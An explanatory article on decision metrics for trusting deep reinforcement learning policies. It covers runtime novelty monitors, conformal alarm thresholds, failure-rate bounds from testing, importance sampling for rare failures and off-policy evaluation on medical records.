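# Decision metrics for when to trust a deep reinforcement learning policy

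## What has to be decided before a learned policy is given control?

A decision metric for a deep reinforcement learning policy is a number, with a rule for acting on it, that an operator uses to decide whether the policy should control a machine or process. In *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Selby and Staley (2022) used the name for a score that measures how far an episode has drifted from training conditions. A trusted controller (human or otherwise) replaces the policy once the drift is larger than the operator will tolerate. Operators can also base this kind of decision on a failure rate from tests, an estimate of uncertainty, or a running forecast of failure.

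Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. At each step the agent, which is the program doing the learning, observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. It then receives a reward, a number that the designer has attached to outcomes, and the surroundings move to a new state. One run from start to finish is an episode. The policy, written π, is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. The return is the sum of rewards over the episode, usually discounted, so that a reward k steps away counts only γ<sup>k</sup> as much as one now, with γ between 0 and 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

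$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r(s_k, a_k)\right]$$

A value function gives the return that the agent can expect from a given state onwards. A common version, Q, scores each action separately. In the recursive form that appears in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust* (2021), the value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards:

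$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

where s′ is the next state. The "deep" in deep reinforcement learning means that a neural network represents the policy, the values or both.

Using value as a measure of trust has two problems, even though a low value ought to mean that things are going badly. The network learned its values from the same experience as its actions, so an input that causes errors in one may well cause errors in the other. Value also measures expected reward, which need not track the risk of the accident that the operator is worried about.

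Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, describe the usual path to deployment, in which developers train a policy until its performance is acceptable, then freeze the network's parameters and deploy it. The frozen network computes an action by multiplying its input numbers by stored weights and passing the results through simple functions. No step compares the input with the training data, so an image of pure static from a broken camera produces an action just as a clear view of the road does. Some policies output a probability for each action, which can look like confidence. But the formula forces the probabilities to add up to one whatever the input, so the network can still put 97% on turning left when the image is static. Haider and colleagues say that such systems "fail silently". Any sign of doubt has to come from tests beforehand or from an extra computation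 that runs beside the policy.

### Two decisions

Before deployment, the operator decides whether to use the policy in a given setting at all. During operation, the operator, or more often a program, decides whether the policy should keep control. The first decision depends on how the policy behaves across a range of conditions, and there is time to run thousands of simulated episodes before making it. The second may come up many times a second, and it concerns a single episode whose outcome is not yet known.

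*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) frames the decision before deployment as a contract with four parts: a distribution of operating conditions, a maximum failure probability (5% by default), a tolerated risk of approving a bad policy (10% by default) and a fallback controller. The procedure estimates the policy's risk of breaking the contract and adds a safety margin. It approves the policy if the estimate plus the margin is within the failure limit, and rejects it if the estimate alone exceeds the limit. Otherwise, it abstains and the fallback controller runs the plant. The 10% limit applies to the probability that a candidate is both unsafe and approved, so if only half of all candidates are approved, up to one in five of those approved could be unsafe.

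*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) is an early description of how to make the decision during operation, by detecting uncertainty and defaulting to a safer policy when the system leaves its "comfort zone". The power-grid controller in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) does this with an uncertainty score. When the score reaches a threshold that the designers set on held-out data, a conventional optimiser, instead of the learned policy, computes the next control step.

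Before giving a learned policy control, the operator has to decide what counts as failure, where the policy is supposed to work, and what happens if it does not have control.

Failure must be defined separately because the reward rarely defines it. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys logical languages for writing such definitions. In its example, a robot in an office building must never enter the conference room while it is occupied and must eventually visit the break room. A monitor can detect a forbidden entry when it happens, but it can only be certain that the robot has failed to visit the break room once time runs out, so the definition must include a deadline.

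The definition of failure can change how a single episode is judged. Haider and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to carry a box to a target and counted two bad outcomes, which were not getting the box to the target and dropping it from more than 10 cm. When the box slid across the table, which never happened in training, the arm missed the target in 56 of 100 episodes and dropped the box in 68. So in at least 12 episodes the arm dropped the box but still completed the task, and an operator who looked only at task success would have judged those episodes acceptable.

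Any claim about the policy applies only within its operating range, which engineers call the operational design domain. Jang and colleagues build theirs from 70% normal and 30% stressful conditions. In their simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4% of the approved policies were unsafe. That share rose to 19.4% when actual conditions departed from the contract by 30% without recalibration.

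The fallback controller may be a person, a simpler program or an instruction to stop. It has to be safe from the state in which it takes over. For example, stopping is sensible for a delivery robot on a pavement but unsafe halfway across a road.

### Three quantities that can disagree

The available metrics estimate three things: how often the policy fails, how unfamiliar the current situation is, and how likely the policy is to fail from the current state. For example, a delivery robot might learn to drive between a warehouse and its loading bay on dry floors. Then, one winter morning, someone leaves the bay door open and clear ice forms inside.

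The failure rate is an average over the operating range. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the robot fails on 0.5% of dry runs and 40% of icy ones, and that 2% of runs are icy. The overall rate is 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 40%, or about 1.3%. The robot correctly passes a test with a 5% limit, but the average is a poor guide to a particular morning, because the failure rate is 40% if there is ice.

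A novelty score rises as the situation becomes less like training, but what it detects depends on what it compares. Clear ice looks much like a clean floor, so a score that compares camera images may stay low until the robot reaches the ice. A score that compares the robot's predicted movement with its actual movement will react to the ice, but only once the wheels have begun to slip. The test suite in *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) includes a fault of this sort, which rescales the simulated vehicle's movements as a change in friction or mass would. "Out-of-distribution" (OOD), the field's term for conditions unlike the training data, covers both unfamiliar images and unfamiliar movement, so it is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which is meant.

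The failure probability from here is the chance that this episode ends in failure, given everything observed so far and assuming that the policy keeps control. It can change from second to second, and is higher when the robot is rolling fast towards the ice with a person nearby than when it is creeping along an empty bay. Its average over all starting situations in the operating range equals the failure rate, which is the only firm link between the quantities. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) presents a monitor meant to estimate this probability for robots that act on images and language. At each step, it produces a failure score between 0 and 1 from the episode so far. The score can be read as a probability only if failure follows about 30% of the moments that score 0.3, and likewise for other scores.

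Here is how the quantities might look in four situations, supposing that the policy pays no attention to the colour of the floor:

| Situation | Novelty of the image | Novelty of the movement | Failure probability from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry corridor | low | low | low |
| Clear ice just ahead | low | low until the wheels slip | high |
| New yellow floor paint, normal grip | high | low | low |
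| Tight doorway that the robot often clipped in training | low | low | high |

The failure rate is 1.3% in every row. People tend to forget the doorway case, in which a policy is bad at something it has seen many times. No novelty score can detect that weakness. Selby and Staley say that safety-critical use needs more assurance than a finding that conditions match training. The paint is the opposite case. Haider and colleagues note that an unknown situation need not lead to a harmful decision, and their robot arm still succeeded in 89 of 100 episodes when the box started near the edges of the table.

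### How to judge an alarm

A monitor computes a score at every step and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. A missed failure is an episode in which the policy fails and the monitor raises no alarm or raises it too late to matter. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without the target event in which the monitor still raises an alarm. According to *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), missed detections may let hazardous operation continue, while false alarms cause needless shutdowns or lead operators to ignore the alerts.

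Whether an alarm is false depends on the target event. An alarm at the yellow paint is correct if the target is a change in the surroundings, but false if the target is failure. A false-alarm rate therefore can't be interpreted without knowing both the target event and whether the rate is per step or per episode. At a rate of 1% per step, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 500-step episode would be 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or more than 99%, if the steps were independent. Real scores are correlated from step to step, which lowers the figure, though usually not to anywhere near 1%.

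AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score ranks cases, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose icy runs are the positive cases, and three of them score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, while three dry runs score 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The icy run scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A high AUROC shows that some threshold could separate the cases fairly well, but not which one. It also depends on how positive cases are defined, so any ambiguity in that definition remains.

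AUROC can also mislead when faults always start late in an episode, because any score that drifts upwards with time will appear to detect them. Mittag and colleagues guard against this by comparing each score after the fault begins with a score from the same step of a clean episode, run under training conditions with no fault or shift added. One of their eight detectors looked good on the raw comparison, but its AUROC fell to 0.539, close to chance, with this matching.

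Detection delay is the time between the start of a fault or shift and the first alarm. When a detector never fires, Mittag and colleagues record the alarm at the last step of the episode. Their episodes run for up to 500 steps and the fault starts at step 166, so a complete miss can enter the average as a delay of about 333 steps. A moderate average may therefore come from a detector that responds quickly in half the episodes and misses the fault in the rest. Operators often have more use for the time between the alarm and the critical event, such as a box hitting the floor. Haider and colleagues measure this time because even an alarm with a short delay is useless if it comes after the event.

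### A threshold from 99 clean episodes

How high should the threshold be? One part of the answer, the part about false alarms, has a simple recipe called conformal calibration. Run the policy for 99 clean episodes with the monitor switched on but no power to intervene. From each episode keep only the highest score it reached. Sort these 99 maximum scores and, for a false-alarm target of 5%, take the 95th smallest as the threshold. In general, with M episodes and a target δ, the threshold is the k-th smallest maximum, where

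$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 100 × 0.95 = 95.

The 5% limit follows from counting. Suppose one new clean episode is added, making 100. If they all come from the same process, the new episode's maximum is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 (lowest) to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 96th or higher, which has a probability of 5 in 100 (ties can only lower this). Because the rule uses the maximum, the 5% covers the whole episode, including all 500 chances to be wrong. This holds whatever the distribution of the scores and however the policy was trained. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, proves the bound for a score that accumulates over an episode, so that the last value is also the highest. The score was used to monitor robots that had learned by imitating people.

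Agia and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* calibrate only on successful episodes, so the bound covers alarms during future successful episodes. Calibrating on all clean episodes, including occasional failures, instead bounds alarms under unchanged conditions. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* also lets the threshold vary with time, because failure scores naturally change during a run and a fixed threshold fits some parts of it badly.

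Small samples limit how low a false-alarm rate the rule can guarantee. With 19 episodes and a 5% target, k is 19, so the threshold is the highest score seen. With fewer than 19, k exceeds the number of episodes, so the rule can't set a threshold for that target. Agia set the threshold for a real chair-pushing robot at the 95% level from 10 successful runs, but ten runs can support a bound of 1 in 11 at best, about 9%. The monitor then raised one false alarm in ten successful test runs, which is consistent with either figure. The bound is also an average over all possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 99 episodes, the true false-alarm rate will typically differ from 5% by a couple of percentage points in either direction.

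The bound holds only for new episodes of the same kind as the calibration set. If the warehouse changes its lighting, the 5% bound no longer applies, even if the robot still drives well. As Agia notes, the rule also doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch failures, because the calibration set contains none. A monitor that drew its scores at random would meet the same 5% bound.

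## How many tests does it take to show that a policy rarely fails?

The simplest decision metric is the number of failures in n test episodes, and it needs no monitor. The operator approves the policy if the count is low enough to rule out a failure rate above some limit. A policy that fails too often can still, by luck, complete a few episodes without failing, so n must be large enough to make that unlikely.

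Suppose the policy fails with probability F in each episode and the episodes are independent. The chance that all n episodes are clean is then (1 − F)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of F at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad F_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 300 clean runs the bound is 0.99%, which supports a claim that the failure rate is below about 1%. Claiming a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. When the number of clean runs, n, is large, the bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

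The 95% applies to the test procedure, not to a particular policy. If a developer tests 100 versions that each fail slightly more than 1% of the time, we can expect up to five to pass a 300-run test, and the developer may well ship one of those.

Tests on real robots are usually much shorter than this, typically 20 to 40 trials according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). Twenty runs without a failure give an upper bound of 13.9% on the failure rate. For the same record, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate, which allows a failure rate of up to 16.8%. The survey's figure is higher because it comes from a two-sided interval, with 2.5% of the error on each side. An operator who only worries about the failure rate being too high can use the one-sided figure of 13.9%.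 Another survey, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), repeats a warning from Kress-Gazit and colleagues that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

If the test produces k failures, the bound is the value of F at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} F^i (1-F)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

| Failures | Upper bound after 300 runs | Runs needed to support "below 1%" |
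|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.57% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.08% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.56% | 773 |

One failure in 300 runs raises the bound by more than half. The right-hand column is valid only if the operator chooses the number of runs before testing.

### Stopping when the results look good

Extending a test after a failure raises the chance of wrongly approving a policy. An operator might plan 299 runs against a 1% limit, see one failure, and extend the test to 473 runs, approving the policy if there are no more failures. A policy that fails exactly 1% of the time then has two chances to pass, and its probability of approval rises from 5% to about 7.6%. A second extension, to 628 runs, raises it to 9.3%. If the operator keeps extending the test indefinitely, approval is certain, because the failure count will eventually fall within the allowed limit by chance.

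Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, describe adding trials after an inconclusive result as a form of p-hacking, which means repeating an analysis until chance delivers the desired answer. An extreme case is to stop after a run of successes. Kuang and Leung (2019), in *Leveraging Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Effective Policy Adoption and Validation*, analyse a rule that ends testing after m successes in a row. If each trial succeeds with probability s, the average number of trials before this happens is

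$$\frac{1-s^m}{(1-s)\,s^m}$$

With s = 0.6 and m = 10, the expected number of trials is 411. A policy that fails 40% of the time will therefore eventually produce ten clean runs in a row, and a report of only those ten would support an upper bound of 26% on its failure rate. Kuang and Leung's decision rule partly guards against this by making adoption depend on how many trials the streak took.

A sequential test lets the operator check the results after every run, but it sets a stricter standard from the start. To test a policy against the 1% limit, the operator starts with an evidence score of 1. After each run, the operator multiplies the score by the probability of that outcome for a good policy (say, one that fails 0.1% of the time) divided by its probability for one that fails exactly 1% of the time. A clean run multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and a failure multiplies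 it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. The operator approves the policy when the score reaches 20.

If the true failure rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 1.009 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. If the true rate is higher, the score tends to shrink. In either case, by Ville's inequality, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20. The 5% limit therefore holds no matter how often the tester checks the results. This requires slightly more runs when there are no failures (332 instead of 299) and a larger increase after one failure (587 instead of 473).

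*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) uses the same technique to compare two policies. Each trial gives both policies a score between 0 and 1, and the test multiplies the evidence by 1 + ξ(r<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>0</sub>), where r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>0</sub> are the new and old policies' scores. The tester can change the stake ξ, also between 0 and 1, from trial to trial but must choose it before seeing the next result. A fixed plan of 50 runs per policy on each of five real-robot tasks would have taken 500 runs. The 2025 test, which uses only success or failure, took 376 and left three of the five comparisons undecided. The 2026 test reduced the total to 286 by giving partial credit for completed subtasks.

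Partial credit reduces the number of runs needed because each run provides more information, but it also changes what the test measures. A policy can complete more subtasks on average and still collide more often, so an operator concerned about collisions has to count them and can't use partial credit to reduce the number of runs.

### What the average return hides

Developers who know a policy's mean return still need to count its failures, because a policy that occasionally fails badly can have a higher mean than one that never fails. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a fast policy earns 100 points on a normal run and −1,000 in a collision, and that it collides once in 1,000 runs. Its mean return is 98.9. A slower policy that never collides earns 98 every time, so the fast policy has the higher mean. The fast policy also has a 74% chance of completing a 300-run test without a collision,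 in which case its measured mean is 100.

A larger penalty for collisions would correct the ranking if the test could measure the mean accurately, but it makes the mean harder to measure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the standard guarantee. If losses lie between 0 and a, the number of episodes that suffices to keep the true average loss from exceeding the measured one by more than ε, except with probability δ, is

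$$n \ge \frac{a^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Making the range 100 times larger therefore multiplies the number of episodes by 10,000. Uesato and colleagues also consider a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles without one. For that company, a car that crashes more than once per 100 million miles is worse than no car. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 300 million miles without an accident to show that a car crashes less often than that.

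A tail measure uses only the worst results. One example is the average return of the worst 5% of episodes, also known as the conditional value at risk. In 1,000 runs of the fast policy, the lowest 50 would typically contain one collision and 49 normal runs, for an average of 78. The slow policy still scores 98, so it now ranks above the fast one. A tail average also reflects severity, whereas a failure count treats a scrape and a serious crash alike if both meet the definition of failure.

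But the average of the worst 5% of runs still dilutes failures much rarer than 5%. If the fast policy collided once in 10,000 runs, its tail average would be 97.8, almost the same as the slow policy's. A tail average makes better use of the collisions a test finds, but it doesn't make the test more likely to find any. A 300-run test leaves only 15 runs to average, and these will usually include no collision.

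### Searching where failures are likely

Uesato and colleagues tried to find failures by choosing the starting conditions of each test. They used two simulated tasks. In one, a humanoid had to stay standing, and it failed if its head dropped below 0.7 m. In the other, a racing car had to follow a track, and it failed if it hit a wall. Starting poses and track shapes came from fixed distributions.

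Five agents were trained for each task. The median humanoid policy, trained for about 300,000 episodes, failed once every 110,000 episodes. Even a random test as long as training would therefore have had about a 6.5% chance of finding no failures.

The first step is to learn a failure predictor f(x), which estimates the probability that the policy will fail from starting condition x. The finished policy fails too rarely to provide examples, but earlier versions failed more often, and the training logs contain those failures. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on the last 200,000 training episodes for the humanoid and the last 150,000 for the car. Its inputs were the starting condition, how far training had progressed and, where it applied, how much random exploration the policy was using. They then evaluated the network at the finished policy's settings.

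This relies on the finished policy failing from the same kinds of start as its predecessors, but less often. The predictor only has to rank the starts correctly to guide the search for failures, so it still works if every value is 100 times too high.

The tester draws 10,000 poses (or 1,000 tracks), runs the policy only from the one that the predictor rates most likely to fail, and repeats until the policy fails. This took a median of 33 episodes for the humanoid instead of 110,000, and 5 for the car instead of 1,000. The humanoid search took 6 minutes of computing time, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours. A simpler method, which reran the starts that had caused failures in training, took a median of 10,000 episodes on the humanoid. It found no failures for one humanoid agent, so the testers had to use random sampling instead.

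### From finding failures to estimating their rate

A search of this kind shows that the policy can fail, but not how often it will fail in service, because the tester picked the worst starts on purpose. To recover the rate, the tester has to correct for that choice. The method is importance sampling. (The same kind of reweighting can be applied to data recorded under another policy.)

Let p(x) be the density of starting conditions in normal operation, and let f(x) now stand for the true failure probability from x. The failure rate is F = ∫ p(x) f(x) dx. The tester draws starts from a different density q(x), records C = 1 for a failure and C = 0 otherwise, and weights each result by p(x)/q(x):

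$$\hat F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, C_i$$

If icy starts appear in the test ten times as often as in service, each failure on ice counts for a tenth. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, because q cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,C\right] = \int q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)\,dx = \int p(x) f(x)\,dx = F$$

This holds for any q that is positive wherever failures can occur. The choice of q affects only how much the estimate varies from one test to the next. Since C is 0 or 1, C² = C, and the variance of a single weighted result is

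$$\int \frac{p(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)}\,dx - F^2$$

Only the first term depends on q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\left(\int p\sqrt{f}\,dx\right)^2 = \left(\int \frac{p\sqrt{f}}{\sqrt{q}}\cdot\sqrt{q}\,dx\right)^2 \le \int \frac{p^2 f}{q}\,dx \cdot \int q\,dx = \int \frac{p^2 f}{q}\,dx$$

The left side doesn't contain q, so it is the lowest value that the first term can take. The two sides are equal only when p√f/√q is proportional to √q, which means that the best density is

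$$q^*(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

The square root matters a great deal. The warehouse robot meets ice on 2% of runs, and it fails on 40% of icy runs and 0.5% of dry ones. The square-root rule makes about 15% of the test runs icy and cuts the number of runs needed for a given precision almost in half. Sampling in proportion to f itself would make 62% of the runs icy and give no improvement over random testing. Dry-floor failures make up 38% of all failures, and with so few dry runs, each dry-floor failure would have to be weighted by 2.6, which adds enough noise to cancel the gain. The same cancellation happens whenever every start has some chance of failure.

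In practice, the tester draws a start from p, keeps it with probability √f(x), using the predictor's value for f(x), and otherwise draws again. The tester runs the policy only from starts that are kept. Errors in the predictor make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, as long as the predicted value is never zero where a failure is possible.

Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needed for its estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. For the car, guided sampling needed 750 episodes and random sampling needed 11,000. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 and 510,000. Guided sampling reduces the number of episodes much less here than in the search for a single failure (34-fold instead of 3,100-fold on the humanoid), because an estimate of the rate has to account for all the ways the policy can fail.

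They also used the method to choose among 50 versions of a humanoid policy saved during training. In random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so the test could not rank those 36. Guided sampling picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. The failure rate did not fall steadily during training, so choosing the last version would have been a poor rule.

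### When the predictor misses a way of failing

Suppose one start in 10,000 always makes the policy fail, but no earlier version failed there and the predictor rates it as safe. If guided sampling visits that start 100 times less often than random sampling would, a test of 15,000 runs has only a 1.5% chance of visiting it at all, compared with 78% for random sampling. If the guided test does visit it once, that failure has a weight of 100 and adds 0.67 percentage points to the estimated failure rate, when the true contribution is 0.01. The estimate is still exactly right when averaged over many such tests, but almost every individual test misses this start and so underestimates the failure rate.

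*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which is about rare failures of language models, calls this "under-coverage". The test results may show no sign of it. Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates only because they had also run 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes.

They give some reasons to think the risk is tolerable. A predictor trained on weaker policies tends to overestimate failure, and their humanoid predictor was built to give higher values to poses far from its training examples. A tester can also run random sampling in parallel and use that estimate if several failures turn up, which at most doubles the amount of testing. But they accept that the method is insufficient if the finished policy's failures look nothing like those of the weaker policies. That seems quite possible for a policy that learned a new strategy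 late in training.

A partial remedy is to draw a fixed share of the tests from the original distribution. With a share of 20%, no weight can exceed 5, so one surprising failure can't dominate the estimate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this mixture for language models. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, use a similar mixture for simulated robots, mainly to collect training data. Their learned risk score selects difficult terrain or external forces. In the example above, though, a 20% share would raise the chance of visiting the missed start at least once in 15,000 runs to only about 26%.

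He and colleagues also point to a difficulty when the tester chooses a disturbance at every step, not just at the start. An episode's weight is then the product of the ratios at each step, so 100 steps with a ratio of 1.1 each give a weight of almost 14,000.

### Many simulated runs and a few real ones

All these savings depend on being able to start the policy from any chosen condition thousands of times, which in practice means a simulator. A simulator can be wrong about friction or lighting, so a failure rate measured in it is a fact about the simulator. Badithela and colleagues use a small number of real trials to correct it. They run the policy on n real set-ups and on simulated copies of the same set-ups, and then on N further simulated ones. With Y for a real score and S for a simulated one, the estimate of real performance is

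$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{pairs}} (Y_i - S_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{\text{all}} S_j$$

If the simulated average is 0.80 and the real score is 0.06 lower on average across the pairs, the estimate is 0.74. Running more simulations can make the simulated average as precise as the tester likes. The precision of the average difference depends on the number of pairs and on how closely the simulator tracks reality from case to case. Combining real and simulated results helps only if the difference between them, Y − S, varies less than the real score Y.

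In the main experiment, a robot arm picked up toy kitchen items and placed them on a plate, with scores from 0 to 1 and partial credit. The experiment used 60 real objects, each tested from five starting positions, and 700 more simulated objects. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and adding the simulations reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. This saved over 25% of the hardware work needed to reach the same width with real trials alone. With another policy and a correlation of 0.59, the method saved over 20%. When the hardest starting position was removed, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator gave no benefit.

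An interval 16 points wide is useful for measuring average competence but far too wide to show that failures are rare. Suppose 60 real runs and their simulated copies all finish without a failure. By the formula at the start of this section, the policy could still fail in reality while succeeding in simulation in up to 4.9% of cases. A million more simulated runs would not lower that figure. To support a real failure rate below 1% without assuming that the simulator is accurate, the operator still needs roughly 300 real runs without a failure.

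### Are the tests like the job?

Every method in this section assumes that the test conditions are drawn independently, and all but importance sampling assume that they come from the operating distribution. Importance sampling deliberately draws from a different distribution, but it needs the operating distribution to compute the weights. Badithela and colleagues treat their collection of about 120 objects as the population that the robot will meet. If the robot later works in a kitchen with glass jars that were not in the collection, the interval does not apply to them.

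Test runs may not be independent even when the conditions are typical. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be correlated through shared set-ups, operators or continuous operation. Suppose an operator does 30 runs a day for ten days without a failure, and whether the policy fails depends mostly on the light that day. The evidence is then closer to ten independent tests than to 300, and ten tests without a failure give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. Spreading the runs over more days would help more than adding runs on the same days.

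The mix of conditions can also change after the test. If a hard winter raises the share of the warehouse robot's runs on ice from 2% to 20%, its overall failure rate rises from 1.3% to 8.4%, even though the policy and its failure rate on each surface stay the same. An operator who recorded the floor condition in each test can recompute the overall rate for the new mix, but not if the mix includes a condition that never came up in testing, because the failure rate for that condition is unknown.

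## Can recorded data show that a policy is good enough without running it?

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do, using data recorded while another policy was in control. For example, a hospital can't put a new treatment policy in charge of 300 patients just to count the deaths, but it may have records of thousands of patients whom doctors treated using their own judgment.

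The records contain only the outcomes of the doctors' own choices. If they gave a drug that the new policy would have withheld, nobody knows how that patient would have done without it. The evaluator has to estimate that from similar patients who didn't get the drug.

### Reweighting recorded episodes

Importance sampling, which can correct a test for its choice of starting conditions, can also correct for a difference in actions. Let π<sub>b</sub> be the recorded policy and π<sub>e</sub> the new one. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one episode. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the weight of a trajectory as

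$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

This is the probability of the trajectory under the new policy divided by its probability under the recorded one. Both probabilities also depend on how the patient responds to each action, but that response is the same whichever policy chose the action, so it cancels. The evaluator doesn't need a model of the patient, but does need to know π<sub>b</sub>. Doctors don't log the probability of each action they take, as a computer can, so in medicine the evaluator has to estimate π<sub>b</sub> from the same records.

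With n trajectories and returns R<sub>i</sub>, the ordinary and weighted estimators are

$$\hat V_{\text{ord}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} w_i R_i \qquad\qquad \hat V_{\text{wtd}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The ordinary estimator is unbiased as long as the old policy sometimes takes every action that the new one might take. The weighted estimator varies much less and always lies between the lowest and highest recorded returns, but it is biased in small samples. With a single record, for example, the weight cancels and the estimate is the return recorded under the old policy.

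### How many records count?

Suppose each episode has ten steps with two possible actions at each step, and the recorded policy chose between them at random with equal probability. The new policy is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in a given state. A trajectory has a weight of zero unless all ten recorded actions match the new policy's. The chance that all ten match is (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 1,024, so 5,000 recorded trajectories will contain about five matches, each with a weight of 1,024.

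The effective sample size expresses this as a number of equally weighted records:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is n, the number of records. With only five matching records, it is (5 × 1,024)² / (5 × 1,024²) = 5, because the other 4,995 records have zero weight.

If all five matching episodes were successes, the ordinary estimate of the success rate would be 5 × 1,024 / 5,000, or 102%, which is impossible. With seven matching successes, it would be 143%. The weighted estimate would be 100% in both cases. But five successes out of five are weak evidence, however many episodes were recorded in total. By the formula for clean test runs, they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

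Matches become much rarer as episodes get longer. With 20 steps, only about one recorded episode in a million would match. Matches are more common when the two policies are similar. If the recorded policy had taken the new policy's action 90% of the time at each step, 35% of the ten-step episodes would match, or about 1,740 of the 5,000. Recorded data are therefore most informative about new policies that differ little from the recorded one.

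Real medical data can give an effective sample size as small as the one in the invented example. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) reports an effective sample size of 1.9 from 500 patients. One patient carried two-thirds of the total weight, even with the ratio capped at each step. The paper's value estimates come from a different method, fitted Q evaluation, to which this figure doesn't directly apply. The effective sample size can be low even when episodes are very short. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) reports one of about 94 from 44,894 stroke patients with only two decisions each.

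### Piecing episodes together

Fitted Q evaluation avoids the need for whole episodes to match. It trains a new value function to satisfy, as nearly as possible,

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi_e(a' \mid s')\, Q(s',a')$$

for every recorded step from s to s′, and then averages the values of the new policy's actions in the starting states. One patient's record can supply the first step and another's the second. The cost is that the network has to guess wherever the new policy's action is missing from the records.

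Those guesses can be badly wrong. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that policies learned from sepsis records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated almost all of these patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. The algorithm had hardly any untreated cases to learn from, so it estimated that a rarely used option might be better. Using the values the policy learned in training is even worse, because the policy has already picked the actions that those values overrate. In about 450 training runs, Rhee found that these values gave estimates 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q evaluation.

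Gottesman and colleagues also compared several estimators on 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The policy chose among 25 combinations of fluid and drug doses every four hours, and the return was based on +100 for survival and −100 for death. They split the data at random 50 times, learning a policy from one part and evaluating it on the other. The unweighted estimates varied by many orders of magnitude more than the range of possible values. Estimates from a learned model of the patients were steadier, but some were as high as 70, when a value of 50 already implied that nobody died. The learned policy scored higher than the doctors under one weighted estimator, which used this model to reduce its variance. The advantage disappeared under a weighted estimator that didn't use the model.

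### Adopting a policy only if a lower bound is high enough

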